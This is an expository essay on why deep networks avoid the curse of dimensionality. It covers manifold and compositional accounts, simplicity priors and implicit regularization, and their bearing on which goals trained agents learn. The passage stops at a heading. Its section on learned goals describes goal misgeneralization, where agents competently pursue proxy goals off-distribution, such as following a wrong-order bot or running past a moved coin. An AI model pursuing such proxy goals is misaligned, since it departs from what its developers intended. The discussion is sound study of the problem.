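# What explanations of deep learning's escape from the curse of dimensionality imply for goal generalization

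## The curse of dimensionality and the question about learned goals

The curse of dimensionality is that the data or parameters needed to learn an arbitrary function grow exponentially with the number of input variables. A colour photograph of only 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, and classical estimates imply that no feasible dataset would be enough to learn an arbitrary function of that many variables. Yet deep neural networks learn to classify photographs and continue text using datasets of feasible size. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, organized in layers. Training adjusts the weights, usually by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error on the training examples.

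Why this works is a question in learning theory, but the answers also bear on AI safety. Many trained systems take actions, such as playing games, writing software or carrying out errands for a user. Training rewards such a system for what it does in training situations. Many functions are compatible with that training, and what the system pursues in other situations depends on which one it has learned. An explanation of how networks learn at all is partly a claim about which functions they tend to learn.

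### How fast the cost grows

Suppose a function of d variables is known only to have smoothness r, roughly the number of times one can differentiate it and still get bounded results. A network needs at least about ε^(-d/r) parameters to approximate every such function to within an error ε. Poggio, Mhaskar and colleagues (2016), in *Why and When Can Deep*, call this exponential dependence on d the curse of dimensionality, and note that no reasonable method improves on it if smoothness is the only assumption.

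For r = 1 (a function of bounded slope), an error of 0.1 and ten variables, the bound is 0.1^(-10), or ten billion parameters, up to a constant factor. Cutting each of the ten axes into ten intervals gives a grid of ten billion cells. A function of bounded slope changes little within a cell but can take largely unrelated values in cells that are far apart, so an approximation has to store about one number per cell. Greater smoothness lowers the bound. With r = 2, the ten billion falls to 100,000, but for the 3,072 numbers of the small photograph the bound is still 10^1536.

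The bound assumes that the weights vary continuously with the function they approximate. This assumption comes from a method that Ronald DeVore and colleagues introduced in 1989, which Yarotsky (2016) uses to derive the bound in *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU networks*. Without the assumption, Yarotsky proves a weaker general bound of about ε^(-d/(2r)), which is 100,000 parameters in the worked case and still exponential in d.

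Some such condition is necessary because a single real number can hold unlimited information in its digits. *Do Neural Networks Really Beat the Curse of Dimensionality?* (Mao and Xu, 2026) gives a formula with three parameters that comes arbitrarily close to any continuous function of one variable. Such formulas are useless in practice. *Neural Network Approximation* (2020) explains, for a similar case, that a tiny change in the parameter changes the output so much that the parameter is impossible to select. Mao and Xu therefore count bits instead of parameters. For standard classes of smooth functions, the number of bits needed is again about ε^(-d/r), so the curse remains.

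Data run short in much the same way, and Wu and Maggioni (2026), in *The Manifold-Index Model*, give a short derivation. Given n noisy observations, estimate the function at a point by a local fit to the observations within a distance b. Two errors compete:

- The function varies within the neighbourhood, which contributes a squared error of about b^(2r).
- The neighbourhood holds only about n·b^d observations, so noise contributes a squared error of about 1/(n·b^d).

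Widening the neighbourhood raises the first error and lowers the second. They balance at b = n^(-1/(2r+d)), where the root mean squared error is about n^(-r/(2r+d)). With r = 1 and d = 10, reaching an error of 0.1 takes about a trillion observations, and halving it takes 4,096 times as many. This rate is minimax, meaning no method beats it across all functions of the given smoothness. A learner can do better only on problems with additional structure. In *The Physics of Data and Tasks*, Favero (2025) draws the natural inference that, since networks do learn high-dimensional tasks, the data they learn from must have some hidden structure.

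### Why universal approximation does not help

Introductions to neural networks often cite the universal approximation theorem, which states that a network with a single hidden layer and enough units can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region to any desired accuracy. Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, point out that the classical versions of the theorem give no rates for how the number of units grows with the required accuracy. Constructions that do give rates for arbitrary smooth functions are subject to the curse of dimensionality. Yarotsky's construction, for example, is close to a lookup table. It lays a grid over the input space and fits a small polynomial around each grid point, which takes about ε^(-d/r) weights, up to a logarithmic factor.

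Representation is in any case only one of three things that have to go right. A network of practical size must be able to represent the target function, a feasible amount of data must suffice to learn it, and training must find suitable weights. Jiao and colleagues turn these requirements into an inequality. The expected error of a trained network, beyond what is unavoidable, is at most the sum of three terms:

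- approximation error, the gap between the best network of the given kind and the best possible predictor;
- statistical error, which reflects how far error on the training sample can stray from error on the whole distribution;
- optimization error, the amount by which training falls short of the lowest achievable training error.

A function that a deep network can approximate may still be hard to learn. Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that deep networks of manageable size can approximate every function that a computer can evaluate efficiently. But they also cite a 1986 result that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can learn all such functions from examples. According to *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2017), even for networks with three hidden units, minimizing the training error is NP-hard, which means it is probably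 infeasible in the worst case. Practitioners train far larger networks every day, so the problems they meet must be easier than the worst case, but the theorems do not identify what makes them easier.

### The random-label experiment

An experiment in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) helped shift attention from which functions networks can represent to which ones they tend to learn. The researchers trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The network had 1,649,402 parameters, about 33 for each of the 50,000 training images. They then replaced every training label with a random one and trained the same architecture again with the same settings.

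| Training labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| True | 100% | 85.75% |
| Random | 100% | 9.78% |

Guessing would score about 10% on the test images, so the second network had learned nothing that carried over to them. It still fitted its random labels perfectly, and training took only slightly longer. On ImageNet, with over a million images and a thousand classes, a larger network fitted 95.20% of random labels. Neither CIFAR-10 run in the table used explicit regularization, meaning techniques that discourage overfitting. Adding two common techniques raised test accuracy on the true labels from 85.75% to 89.05%, so they helped but were clearly not the main reason the network generalized.

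Classical learning theory has trouble explaining this result because it attributes good generalization to limited capacity. If a class of functions is too restricted to fit noise, a member that fits the data well has probably captured a real pattern. When the class can fit any labels, a good fit does not support that conclusion, and the standard bounds become vacuous. The architecture and the optimizer alone cannot explain the difference between the two rows of the table either, since both were the same in the two runs and only the relation between images and labels changed.

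For the true labels, too, some weight settings fit every training image but do no better than chance on new ones. Training reached a solution that generalized instead because of an inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner prefer one solution over another when both fit the training data. *Deep learning* (2021), a survey from the statistical side, centres its explanation on an inductive bias that comes from the training algorithm.

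The puzzle now seems less specific to deep networks. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) reproduces harmless overfitting with simple linear models and explains it by soft inductive biases, which favour some solutions without excluding the rest. That correction seems fair, but the explanation still depends on inductive bias, and researchers still have to find out which solutions a given network's bias favours.

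### Four accounts

On the manifold account, learning is feasible because data lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions than the input. For instance, photographs of one face under changing light and pose lie near such a surface in the space of all possible pixel values. How hard learning is then depends mainly on the dimension of the surface rather than the number of pixels.

According to the compositionality account, learning is feasible because target functions are built from parts that each depend on few inputs. Poggio and colleagues give the example of a function that combines eight variables in pairs, then keeps combining the results in pairs until one remains. Each part is a function of two variables, so a deep network with the same structure has to learn several two-variable functions instead of one eight-variable function.

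According to the simplicity-bias account, networks generalize because most of their parameter settings that fit the data compute simple functions, where "simple" means roughly that the function has a short description. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) reports a bias toward simple functions strong enough to cancel out the much larger number of complex functions. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) object in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that they know of no theorem connecting the simplicity of an individual function to good generalization. If they are right, the account also needs the assumption that the functions worth learning are simple in the same sense.

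According to the implicit-regularization account, networks generalize because the path gradient descent takes leads it to particular solutions among those that fit the training data. The clearest case is a linear model with more parameters than data points. If the weights start at zero, gradient descent ends at the solution with the smallest overall weights, even though the training objective contains no term for their size. *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias* (2014) proposed that a similar preference might be central to deep networks, after experiments in which something other than network size appeared to control capacity.

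The manifold and compositionality accounts describe the data and the task, while the simplicity-bias and implicit-regularization accounts describe the learner. All four can therefore be true together, and to some extent they depend on one another, because structure in the data helps only a learner that can exploit it. Mingard and colleagues attribute generalization to an interplay of architecture, training algorithm and data. *Optimal neural network approximation of smooth compositional functions* (2026) likewise argues that low-dimensional data and compositional targets are not competing explanations, and proves rates for problems that have both. The accounts do conflict on one point, the role of gradient descent. If networks generalize because most weight settings that fit the data compute simple functions, then a random choice among those settings should generalize about as well as a trained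 network. The random choice should generalize worse if the path of gradient descent is what selects the simple functions.

### Learned goals

The training distribution is the probability distribution from which a system's training examples or situations come. An input or situation is off-distribution if the training distribution rarely or never produces it. A system's learned goal is the outcome that best summarizes what it competently steers toward, judged only by its behaviour across situations. This definition follows the approach of *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022), which requires neither an internal representation of the goal nor a desire to achieve it.

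A proxy goal is an unintended goal that earns about the same reward as the intended one during training. Goal misgeneralization occurs when a system, outside its training distribution, competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one in training but now differs from it.

A new employee might learn the way from the station to the office by following a colleague every morning. The intended goal is to reach the office, and following the colleague is a proxy goal that works just as well. If the colleague goes to the dentist one morning and the employee follows without a wrong turn, the employee has shown goal misgeneralization. If the employee had instead got lost in heavy fog, the failure would have been one of capability.

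Shah and colleagues describe an artificial agent with much the same problem. It had to visit coloured spheres in a certain order, and during training it shared its simulated world with an expert bot that knew the order. When the researchers substituted a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed that bot, moving skilfully around obstacles and collecting repeated penalties. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which hurt its score less than following the wrong bot did. The reward contained no mistake, since the agent had only ever received it for the correct order. In the standard example, which *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) credits to Langosco and colleagues, a game-playing agent had always found a coin at the end of the level, and it kept running to the end after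 the coin had moved.

In each case, two goals fitted the training equally or almost equally well. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) makes the general point that behaviour in training may not distinguish between two goals that lead to different behaviour elsewhere. According to Shah and colleagues, which goal the system ends up with depends on inductive bias and on accidents such as the random initial weights. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore treats goal generalisation as the problem of predicting, from how an agent was trained, what it will do in environments it has never encountered.

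Standard generalization guarantees do not provide that forecast. As Sterkenburg and colleagues explain, classical theory assumes that training examples and new examples are drawn independently from the same distribution, and it defines a model's true error as its error on that distribution. Two systems that behave identically wherever the training distribution puts any probability therefore have the same true error, however much they differ elsewhere. More data of the same kind cannot distinguish them, just as another hundred ordinary mornings would not show whether the employee was heading for the office or following the colleague. Approximation, statistical and optimization error can all be zero even though the system has learned a proxy goal, because all three concern error on the training distribution, while the question about goals concerns situations from a different one.

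## Theorems about the data: manifolds and compositional functions

The theorems behind the manifold and compositionality accounts add a second assumption to smoothness, about either where the data lie or how the target function is built. They show how much easier this assumption makes learning.

### Data near a low-dimensional surface

In terms of squared error, the minimax rate for a function of d variables with smoothness r is n^(-2r/(2r+d)), where n is the number of examples. With r = 1, reaching a squared error of 0.1 takes about 10^6 examples in ten dimensions and about 10^51 in a hundred, ignoring constant factors. (The trillion observations in the earlier worked case were for a root mean squared error of 0.1, which is a squared error of 0.01.)

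A manifold is a surface, possibly curved, on which a fixed number of coordinates locates each point. The Earth's surface, for example, is a two-dimensional manifold in three-dimensional space. If the inputs lie on a manifold of dimension k, k typically replaces d in the rate, because about n·b^k observations lie within a distance b of a given point. When b is small, this is many more than the n·b^d observations that would be that close if the inputs filled the space. Balancing the same two errors as before then gives a rate of n^(-2r/(2r+k)). For the photograph of 3,072 numbers, reaching a squared error of 0.1 takes about 10^1537 examples if the images fill the space and about a million if they lie on a ten-dimensional surface.

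Critics accept this result but doubt that it explains the success of deep networks. One problem is that the dimension has to be very low. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate of about 50 for ImageNet, and by the formula, learning would still require 10^26 images at that dimension. The number of images depends on the ratio of dimension to smoothness, so a smoother target function would require fewer. But reducing that number to a hundred would take a function with 25 bounded derivatives, and Cagnetta and colleagues consider such numbers unrealistic.

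Another objection comes from kernel methods. A kernel method predicts the output at a new input by a weighted sum over the training examples, where each example's weight depends on a fixed measure of its similarity to the new input. When that measure depends only on distance, the method learns no features. Favero points out that such methods already benefit from smoothness and low dimension, but often do much worse than deep networks on real tasks. Deep networks must therefore exploit some structure that the manifold account leaves out. This seems right, though low dimension could still be part of why either kind of method works at all.

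How networks compare with kernels also depends on the architecture. *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks* (Petrini, 2023) finds that shallow fully connected networks, in which every unit receives every input, learn to ignore irrelevant linear directions but can be poor at learning to ignore rotations or small smooth deformations, in which case a kernel method may be the better choice. Convolutional networks, whose units each take input from a small patch of the image, are much better suited to images, and Petrini finds that networks less sensitive to deformations tend to classify better.

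Low dimension does not guarantee that learning is computationally feasible either. In *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis*, Kiani, Wang and Weber (2024) prove that learning can remain hard when the data lie on a manifold of bounded curvature. They extend known hardness results for Boolean inputs, some of which rest on cryptographic assumptions. A manifold of bounded curvature can still wind through so much of the space that no feasible sample covers it. When they also limit the manifold's volume, learning becomes feasible by simple interpolation between examples. Real datasets probably fall between these cases, with features that vary from one region to another.

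Danhofer and colleagues show where the difficulty lies by writing the target as h(g(x)), where g maps the input to its coordinates on the manifold and h computes the answer from them. Learning h is easy when there are few coordinates. Learning g is easy for standard synthetic examples, such as a sheet rolled up in three dimensions, but it is an open question whether g can be learned efficiently for complex high-dimensional data. In this form, the manifold account is also a claim about composition, because the learner has to find a useful intermediate result, g(x).

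### Functions built from small parts

The simplest compositional functions have the form of a binary tree, like the earlier example with eight variables, which has seven two-variable parts. Poggio and colleagues compare two kinds of network on functions of this form, with d variables and parts of smoothness r:

- A shallow network, with one hidden layer, needs on the order of ε^(-d/r) units to guarantee an error of at most ε.
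- A deep network arranged in the same tree needs on the order of (d-1)·ε^(-2/r) units.

The deep network has a small group of units for each of the d-1 parts. Each group only has to approximate a function of two variables, which takes about ε^(-2/r) units. Because the parts have bounded slope, an error in one of them grows by at most a constant factor before it reaches the output. With r = 1 and ε = 0.1, again ignoring constants, the counts are as follows.

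| Variables | Shallow network | Deep network |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10^8 | 700 |
| 16 | 10^16 | 1,500 |
| 32 | 10^32 | 3,100 |

The table's comparison is not quite like for like, because the shallow bound is the general one for smooth functions, not one specific to compositional functions. Since a shallow network has no general way to use a function's tree structure, Poggio and colleagues infer that shallow networks should also need exponentially many units for compositional functions, and they cite specific functions for which others have proved a gap. Some compositional functions, such as a plain sum of the inputs, need few units in either a shallow or a deep network.

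The deep network's graph only has to contain the function's graph, so one architecture can work for many target functions. Poggio and colleagues also argue that convolutional networks get their exponential advantage from locality, meaning that each unit depends on few inputs, and not from the better-known practice of using the same weights at every position.

The results so far concern how many units a network needs. Jacot, Choi and Wen (2024), in *How DNNs Break the Curse of Dimensionality*, extend the comparison to the number of examples. They consider targets of the form h(g(x)), where g reduces the input to a few numbers, and they are especially interested in symmetries. For example, if rotating the input never changes the answer, g can be the squared length of the input and h a function of that number. A learner that does not know the symmetry in advance has to learn both g and h.

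For such a target, the squared error falls at the slower of the two rates at which g and h could be learned separately. In one synthetic task, g maps 15 dimensions to 3 and has 8 derivatives, while h has only 2. The rate for the composition is then about n^(-0.52). A learner that ignored the composition would face a function of 15 variables with only 2 derivatives, for which the rate is about n^(-0.21). Up to constants, reaching a squared error of 0.1 needs roughly 90 examples at the first rate and 56,000 at the second. In experiments of this kind, deep networks improved faster with more data than shallow networks and kernel methods did, broadly as the theory predicts. The numerical bounds were about ten million times too large, so only their slopes are informative.

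The inputs in these tasks can vary in all 15 dimensions, as long as most of that variation makes no difference to the answer. This improves on the manifold account, which applies only when the inputs lie on a low-dimensional surface. But the guarantee assumes infinitely wide networks and training that finds the best solution to a regularized objective. Jacot and colleagues note that finding this solution is NP-hard even for shallow networks, and that ordinary gradient descent could fail or, under the right conditions, could come close.

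### The Random Hierarchy Model

Cagnetta and colleagues study what gradient descent does with compositional data by inventing a family of artificial classification tasks, the Random Hierarchy Model. Each task generates its data from the label downward:

1. Pick one of n_c classes.
2. Replace the class with one of m equivalent groups of s high-level features, in the way that a picture of a dog might consist of a head and a body.
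3. Replace each of those features with one of m equivalent groups of s features from the level below, and continue for L levels in all.
4. Use the string of d = s^L lowest-level features as the input.

The researchers draw the replacement rules at random when they create a task and then keep them fixed. The m groups that can stand for the same feature are called synonyms. No group can stand for two different features, so the input determines the label, which can be found by working back up the tree.

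In one of their settings, s is 2, L is 3, and there are eight classes, eight synonyms per feature and eight features at each level. The inputs are strings of eight symbols, and the task generates all 8^8 (about 16.8 million) of them. Most of the standard assumptions for escaping the curse fail here. The data fill the whole input space instead of lying on a low-dimensional surface. The label depends on every symbol, and changing a single symbol can change it, so the target is not smooth.

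Deep convolutional networks, with more layers than the hierarchy, still learned these tasks. They needed about n_c·m^L examples, or about 4,096 in this setting, to bring their test error below a tenth of the error from guessing. Because the input length is d = s^L, this number grows only as a power of d. Networks with one hidden layer needed a number of examples proportional to the total number of possible inputs, which grows exponentially with d.

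The formula n_c·m^L follows from how a learner can discover synonyms. For each group of symbols at a given position, the learner can count how often each class occurs when that group is present. Because the rules are random, some groups are more common in some classes than in others. But synonyms have the same class frequencies, because they stand for the same higher-level feature and the choice among them doesn't depend on the class. Groups with matching frequencies are therefore probably synonyms.

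The number of examples this takes depends on two quantities, where v is the number of features at each level:

- **Signal.** For a given class, L successive choices among m options determine which group appears at the position. That makes m^L sequences of choices spread over m·v possible groups, or m^L/(m·v) per group on average. Random deviations from this average have a relative size of about (m^L/(m·v))^(-1/2). Each additional level averages over more choices, so it weakens the signal.
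- **Noise.** Among n training examples, about n/(n_c·m·v) have a given class and a given group at the position. The frequencies estimated from them have a relative error of about (n/(n_c·m·v))^(-1/2).

The signal stands out from the noise once n exceeds n_c·m^L, which is the number the experiments found.

Cagnetta and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified network that sees only one group of symbols, a single step of gradient descent changes the weights for each group according to these same counts. With enough data, synonyms receive the same internal representation. A network can then treat each group as a single symbol, which shortens the input from s^L symbols to s^(L-1), and repeat the process one level up. Measurements on full networks are consistent with this. The second layer stopped distinguishing synonyms at about n_c·m^L training examples, and deeper layers stopped distinguishing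 higher-level synonyms at about the same training-set size.

A control experiment tested whether learning depends on the correlations. The researchers altered the rules so that every feature was equally common in every class, at every level. The target was still a hierarchy of small parts, with a matching network architecture. Yet the networks' test error stayed near chance, even when the training set contained more than 90% of all possible inputs. The networks also failed on the original task when the researchers trained them in a regime where the weights barely move and they learn no features. To generalize, the networks therefore needed more than compositional structure. The parts had to correlate with the labels, and training had to be able to change the networks' features in response.

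It is less certain how much of this applies to natural data. Cagnetta and colleagues estimate that CIFAR-10, with its ten classes, should take between 1,000 and 30,000 examples if it has three levels and 5 to 15 synonyms per feature. That is about what modern networks need, but the researchers chose the numbers of levels and synonyms because they seemed reasonable and did not measure them, so the agreement is weak evidence. The model has stronger theoretical support. *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (Ren, Dandi and colleagues, 2026) proves that gradient-based training of a deep convolutional network can learn the model efficiently under mild conditions. The original work had a proof only for the one-step case.

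### From compositional functions to computable ones

In their 2016 review, Poggio and colleagues treated compositional targets as an important special class. Poggio has since argued that this class contains practically everything a computer can compute. The central notion is compositional sparsity. Danhofer and colleagues call a function of d variables compositionally sparse if it is a composition of parts whose number grows at most polynomially with d, where each part depends on at most a small constant number of variables.

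Poggio and Fraser conjectured in 2024 that every efficiently computable function, meaning one that a computer can evaluate in polynomial time, is compositionally sparse. Danhofer and colleagues prove this by translating the computation into a Boolean circuit. The parts of the composition are the circuit's gates, which are polynomial in number and each take a bounded number of inputs. *A Perspective* (Poggio, 2026) presents compositional sparsity as a single explanation for why deep networks avoid the curse of dimensionality, why training them is tractable and why they generalize.

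One testable prediction Poggio derives is that the feed-forward layers of a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, should tolerate the removal of most of their weights, because each part needs few inputs. He cites reports that some language models keep most of their performance with up to 99% of the weights removed. These reports are consistent with his view, although other explanations of redundant weights would predict something similar.

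The program-synthesis hypothesis goes further and holds that training is in effect a search for a short program, built from small reusable operations, that accounts for the data. The ideal version of this search is Solomonoff induction, a theory from the 1960s that gives each program a prior probability that shrinks exponentially with its length. As *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) notes, the theory depends on the choice of programming language, and a suitable choice can make any finite dataset look simple. Solomonoff induction is also uncomputable, so a network could at best approximate it. The hypothesis would explain the escape from the curse because functions with short programs are a tiny fraction of all functions. Some circuits that researchers have found inside trained networks do resemble small algorithms.

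*Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation* (Jacot, 2025) comes closest to formalizing the hypothesis. It considers residual networks, in which each layer adds a correction to the previous layer's output, and defines a weighted sum of the absolute sizes of their parameters. It proves that, for functions that require enough computation, minimizing this sum while fitting the data amounts to finding a circuit whose number of gates is at most about the square of the minimum. The theorem doesn't show that ordinary training gets close to minimizing the sum. The hypothesis also still lacks an agreed definition of when two settings of continuous weights implement the same program, and an explanation of how gradient descent could search a space too large to enumerate.

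### Does compositional sparsity explain too much?

Every efficiently computable function is compositionally sparse, so compositional sparsity cannot distinguish the functions that networks learn from those they do not. For example, the parity of d bits, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, can be computed by a tree of d-1 two-input gates, so it is about as compositional as a function can be. Yet gradient-based methods cannot learn it efficiently from inputs and labels alone, and it is the simplest case of the altered Random Hierarchy Model on which deep networks failed. The 1986 hardness result mentioned earlier also applies to compositionally sparse functions.

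Danhofer and colleagues accept that compositional sparsity is not sufficient for efficient learning. Poggio is less cautious at times in his 2026 paper. For instance, he argues that gradient-based optimization avoids the curse because the number of parameters is not exponential. This does not follow, because a small network can represent parity and training still fails to find the weights.

Poggio's better reply is that the parts are individually easy to learn if the data expose them. If each training example for parity also listed the running parity after every bit, a learner would only have to learn how to combine two bits. Text often contains intermediate results, such as the steps of a calculation, and Danhofer and colleagues suggest that this is why language models benefit from writing out their reasoning. The reply is plausible, but it moves the explanation from the form of the function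 to the content of the data.

Other properties can make a compositional function learnable. In a staircase function such as x1 + x1·x2 + x1·x2·x3, the last term is hard because it depends on three variables at once, but each term after the first adds one variable to an easier term, so a learner can learn them in order. Danhofer and colleagues cite a proof that layer-by-layer gradient descent learns such functions in polynomial time. *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models* (2026) proves a similar result for hierarchies in which the examples come with many detailed labels, and shows that every circuit of polynomial size has a counterpart of this kind that a residual network can learn. In all these cases, as in the Random Hierarchy Model, the data are structured so that learning part of the function already reduces the error.

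The word "sparse" is also questionable here. The counts in the table above assume d-1 smooth parts, while the theorem about computable functions allows any polynomial number. For the photograph of 3,072 numbers, a cubic polynomial already permits about 29 billion parts. *Comprehensive OOS Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms with Statistical Decision Theory* (2024) doubts that the quantities people want to predict, such as average outcomes given what is known about a case, depend on a few parts with few inputs each. It also quotes an earlier remark by Poggio and colleagues that the compositionality of many tasks may reflect the wiring of the human cortex and the way people describe the world. The theorem about computable functions does not replace that empirical conjecture about particular tasks, because it does not explain why the tasks people care about are among the easy ones. Poggio also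 leaves open whether emotions, drives and other bodily states are efficiently computable.

The compositional theorems therefore explain well how a network of practical size can represent a complicated function. They explain how a network learns such a function only when combined with further assumptions about the data. The Random Hierarchy Model is the clearest example where those assumptions are explicit.

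### Outside the support of the data

The learning rates for manifolds and compositional functions all bound an error averaged over the training distribution. Like the classical guarantees, they therefore don't limit what a learned function does outside the distribution's support, which is roughly the set of inputs the distribution can produce.

On the manifold account, this leaves the learned function's behavior undetermined on nearly all possible inputs, because if the data lie exactly on a ten-dimensional surface in a space of 3,072 dimensions, their support has zero volume. Most inputs off the surface look like noise and hardly matter, but an unusual scene or an altered photograph can also lie off it. Smoothness limits how far the learned function can stray from the target near the surface. If two functions agree on the support and neither has a slope above 1, they can differ by at most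 2δ at a distance δ from it. This bound is useful only for small distances, and it applies only if the learned function is as smooth as the target.

The approximation theorem of Poggio and colleagues shows that a network exists whose largest error anywhere in the input cube is small, whatever the distribution of the data. But many other networks are just as accurate on the support of the data and wrong elsewhere, and the theorem gives no reason to expect training to find one that is accurate everywhere.

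Compositional structure can in principle determine the answer for inputs unlike any in training. Suppose each of the eight variables in the binary tree, and each intermediate result, takes one of ten values. There are 100 million possible inputs, but each of the seven parts has only 100 possible pairs of inputs. A learner that knew the tree and had learned every part on all its pairs would be right on all 100 million inputs, including combinations it had never seen. This requires the learner to have found the correct parts and training to have covered each part's inputs. The learning theorems guarantee neither beyond the training distribution. In versions of the Random Hierarchy Model where some groups of symbols never occur, the rules do not define a correct label for an input that contains such a group.

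A preference for sparse functions also doesn't determine which parts are correct. If two variables x1 and x2 are always equal in training, then a function that uses x1 and x3 fits exactly as well as one that uses x2 and x3 in the same way. The two functions are equally sparse, since they have the same number of parts with the same number of inputs. But they give different outputs once x1 and x2 differ, much as an intended goal and a proxy goal can match in training and then lead to different behavior. Danhofer and colleagues list it as an open problem which of several decompositions a network learns, and whether the architecture, the optimization or the data determines this.

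## Theorems about the learner: simplicity priors and implicit regularization

Two bodies of theory address which function a network learns when several fit the training data. Theorems about simplicity priors describe what share of the possible weight settings computes each function, while theorems about implicit regularization describe the path gradient descent takes from its starting point to its solution.

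### The map from weights to functions

A network's architecture assigns a function to every setting of its weights. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) calls this assignment the parameter-function map. Many settings give the same function. If the weights leading out of a hidden unit are all zero, for example, the weights leading into it can take any values without changing the output. Random weights, such as those a network has before training, therefore produce some functions far more often than others. P(f) is the probability that they produce the function f.

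The simplicity-bias account relies on an upper bound for this probability:

P(f) ≤ 2^(-aK(f)+b)

Here K(f) estimates the Kolmogorov complexity of f, which is the length in bits of its shortest description. The constants a and b depend on the map but not on f. Dingle and colleagues derived the bound in 2018 for a wide class of maps that have short descriptions.

A probable function has a short description because anyone who knows the map can list its functions from most to least probable and identify each one by its position. A function with probability 1/1,000 must be among the first thousand, so about ten bits are enough to give its position. In general, a function with probability P(f) has a description of about log2(1/P(f)) bits, plus a constant for describing the map. Functions that need long descriptions must therefore be improbable.

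The bound still allows a simple function to be rare, and it holds even for a map that makes every function equally likely, so how strongly networks favour simple functions has to be measured. Valle Pérez and colleagues tested a network with seven binary inputs and two hidden layers of 40 units. With 128 possible inputs, there are about 3×10^38 functions, nearly all of which the network can express. Some functions appeared many times in ten billion random weight settings, whereas there would almost certainly have been no repeats if all functions were equally likely. The frequencies fitted a formula that gives the most common function a probability of about 1 in 89 and spreads the probabilities over 39 orders of magnitude. All the common functions were highly compressible.

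There are about 2^K functions of complexity K. Mingard and colleagues found that a network with tanh units had a simplicity bias strong enough to offset this growth, so random weights gave simple and complex functions about equally often. When they made the spread of the random weights eight times as large, the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as probable as the average function, but complex functions were so numerous that random weights mostly produced those. After training on 64 of the 128 inputs, the network with the larger spread made many more errors on simple targets. This comparison is better evidence than a correlation because the architecture stayed the same. But training also started from the more widely spread weights, so the result does not separate the effect of the map from weights to functions from the effect of the starting point.

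### From probability to sample size

Guess and Check is a learning procedure that draws random weights until some setting fits every training example. Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, prove how many examples it needs. If f is the target function, the result has an error below ε with probability at least 1-δ once the number of examples exceeds

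(-ln P(f) + 3 ln(2/δ)) / ε

The main term follows from a short argument:

1. Random weights compute the target about once in 1/P(f) draws, so the procedure rarely tries many more candidates than that.
2. A candidate that is wrong on more than a fraction ε of inputs fits n random examples with probability at most e^(-εn).
3. The chance that some bad candidate fits by luck is therefore at most about e^(-εn)/P(f), which is small once n is well above -ln P(f)/ε.

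If P(f) is 2^(-100), about 800 examples are enough for an error below 10% with 95% confidence, however many weights the network has. Each halving of P(f) raises the number of examples needed by about seven.

This guarantee is useful only if the target has a high probability, but the simplicity bound only limits probability from above. Showing that simple targets are easy to learn also requires a lower bound on P(f). Buzaglo and colleagues supply one for targets that a narrow network can compute. For example, a network with 100 inputs, 1,000 hidden units and one output has 101,000 weights, each of which can take one of Q values, including zero. If five hidden units are enough to compute the target, a random draw of the weights computes it whenever the 500 weights into those units and the five weights out of them have the right values, and the other 995 outgoing weights are zero. The 99,500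 weights into the other hidden units then make no difference. P(f) is therefore at least Q^(-1500), and the number of examples needed for the guarantee scales with 1,500 instead of 101,000.

Buzaglo and colleagues also show that, for such targets, the share of settings that generalize badly, among those that fit the data, shrinks exponentially with the number of examples. This proves a form of the volume hypothesis, the claim that settings that generalize well make up most of the volume of settings that fit the data. The proof covers randomly drawn settings and bounds error only on the training distribution.

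Valle Pérez and colleagues use a related bound that replaces P(f) with the total probability of all functions that fit the training set, which researchers can estimate without knowing the target. The bounds were fairly tight and followed the measured error on CIFAR-10 and other image data. Applying them to trained networks requires assuming that stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from a small random batch of examples, samples nearly uniformly from the parameter settings that fit the training set. Experiments with random sampling, described later, test that assumption.

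### Simplest in which language?

Description length, like Solomonoff induction, depends on the choice of programming language. But switching between two general-purpose languages changes the length of a function's shortest program by at most a constant c, the length of a translator. *From SLT to AIT* (Bushnaq, 2025) shows that a similar result holds for programs with limited time and memory, provided the second language allows somewhat more of both.

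That constant matters when comparing two particular functions. Suppose c is 50 bits, and function A takes 100 bits in one language while function B takes 120. In another language, A might take 130 bits and B only 90, because each length can change by up to 50 bits. Only a gap of more than 100 bits guarantees the same order in both languages. When competing functions are closer than that, "the simplest function that fits the data" has no definite meaning until someone specifies the language.

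For a network, the architecture and the distribution of the random weights together play the role of the language. A convolutional network can detect an edge anywhere in an image with one small set of weights. A fully connected network needs separate weights for each position, so a much smaller share of its weight settings produces the same function.

Bushnaq doubts that every architecture has a prior like that of a general-purpose programming language. A family of polynomials, for example, maps parameters to functions but cannot run arbitrary programs. Transformers that write out intermediate steps can simulate a general-purpose computer with limited resources, but Bushnaq did not manage to prove that this is enough to make the priors match. An argument that a network will learn a certain rule because the rule is short in English or Python therefore assumes that the network's prior also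 favors rules that are short in that language, which nobody has shown in general.

### Singular learning theory

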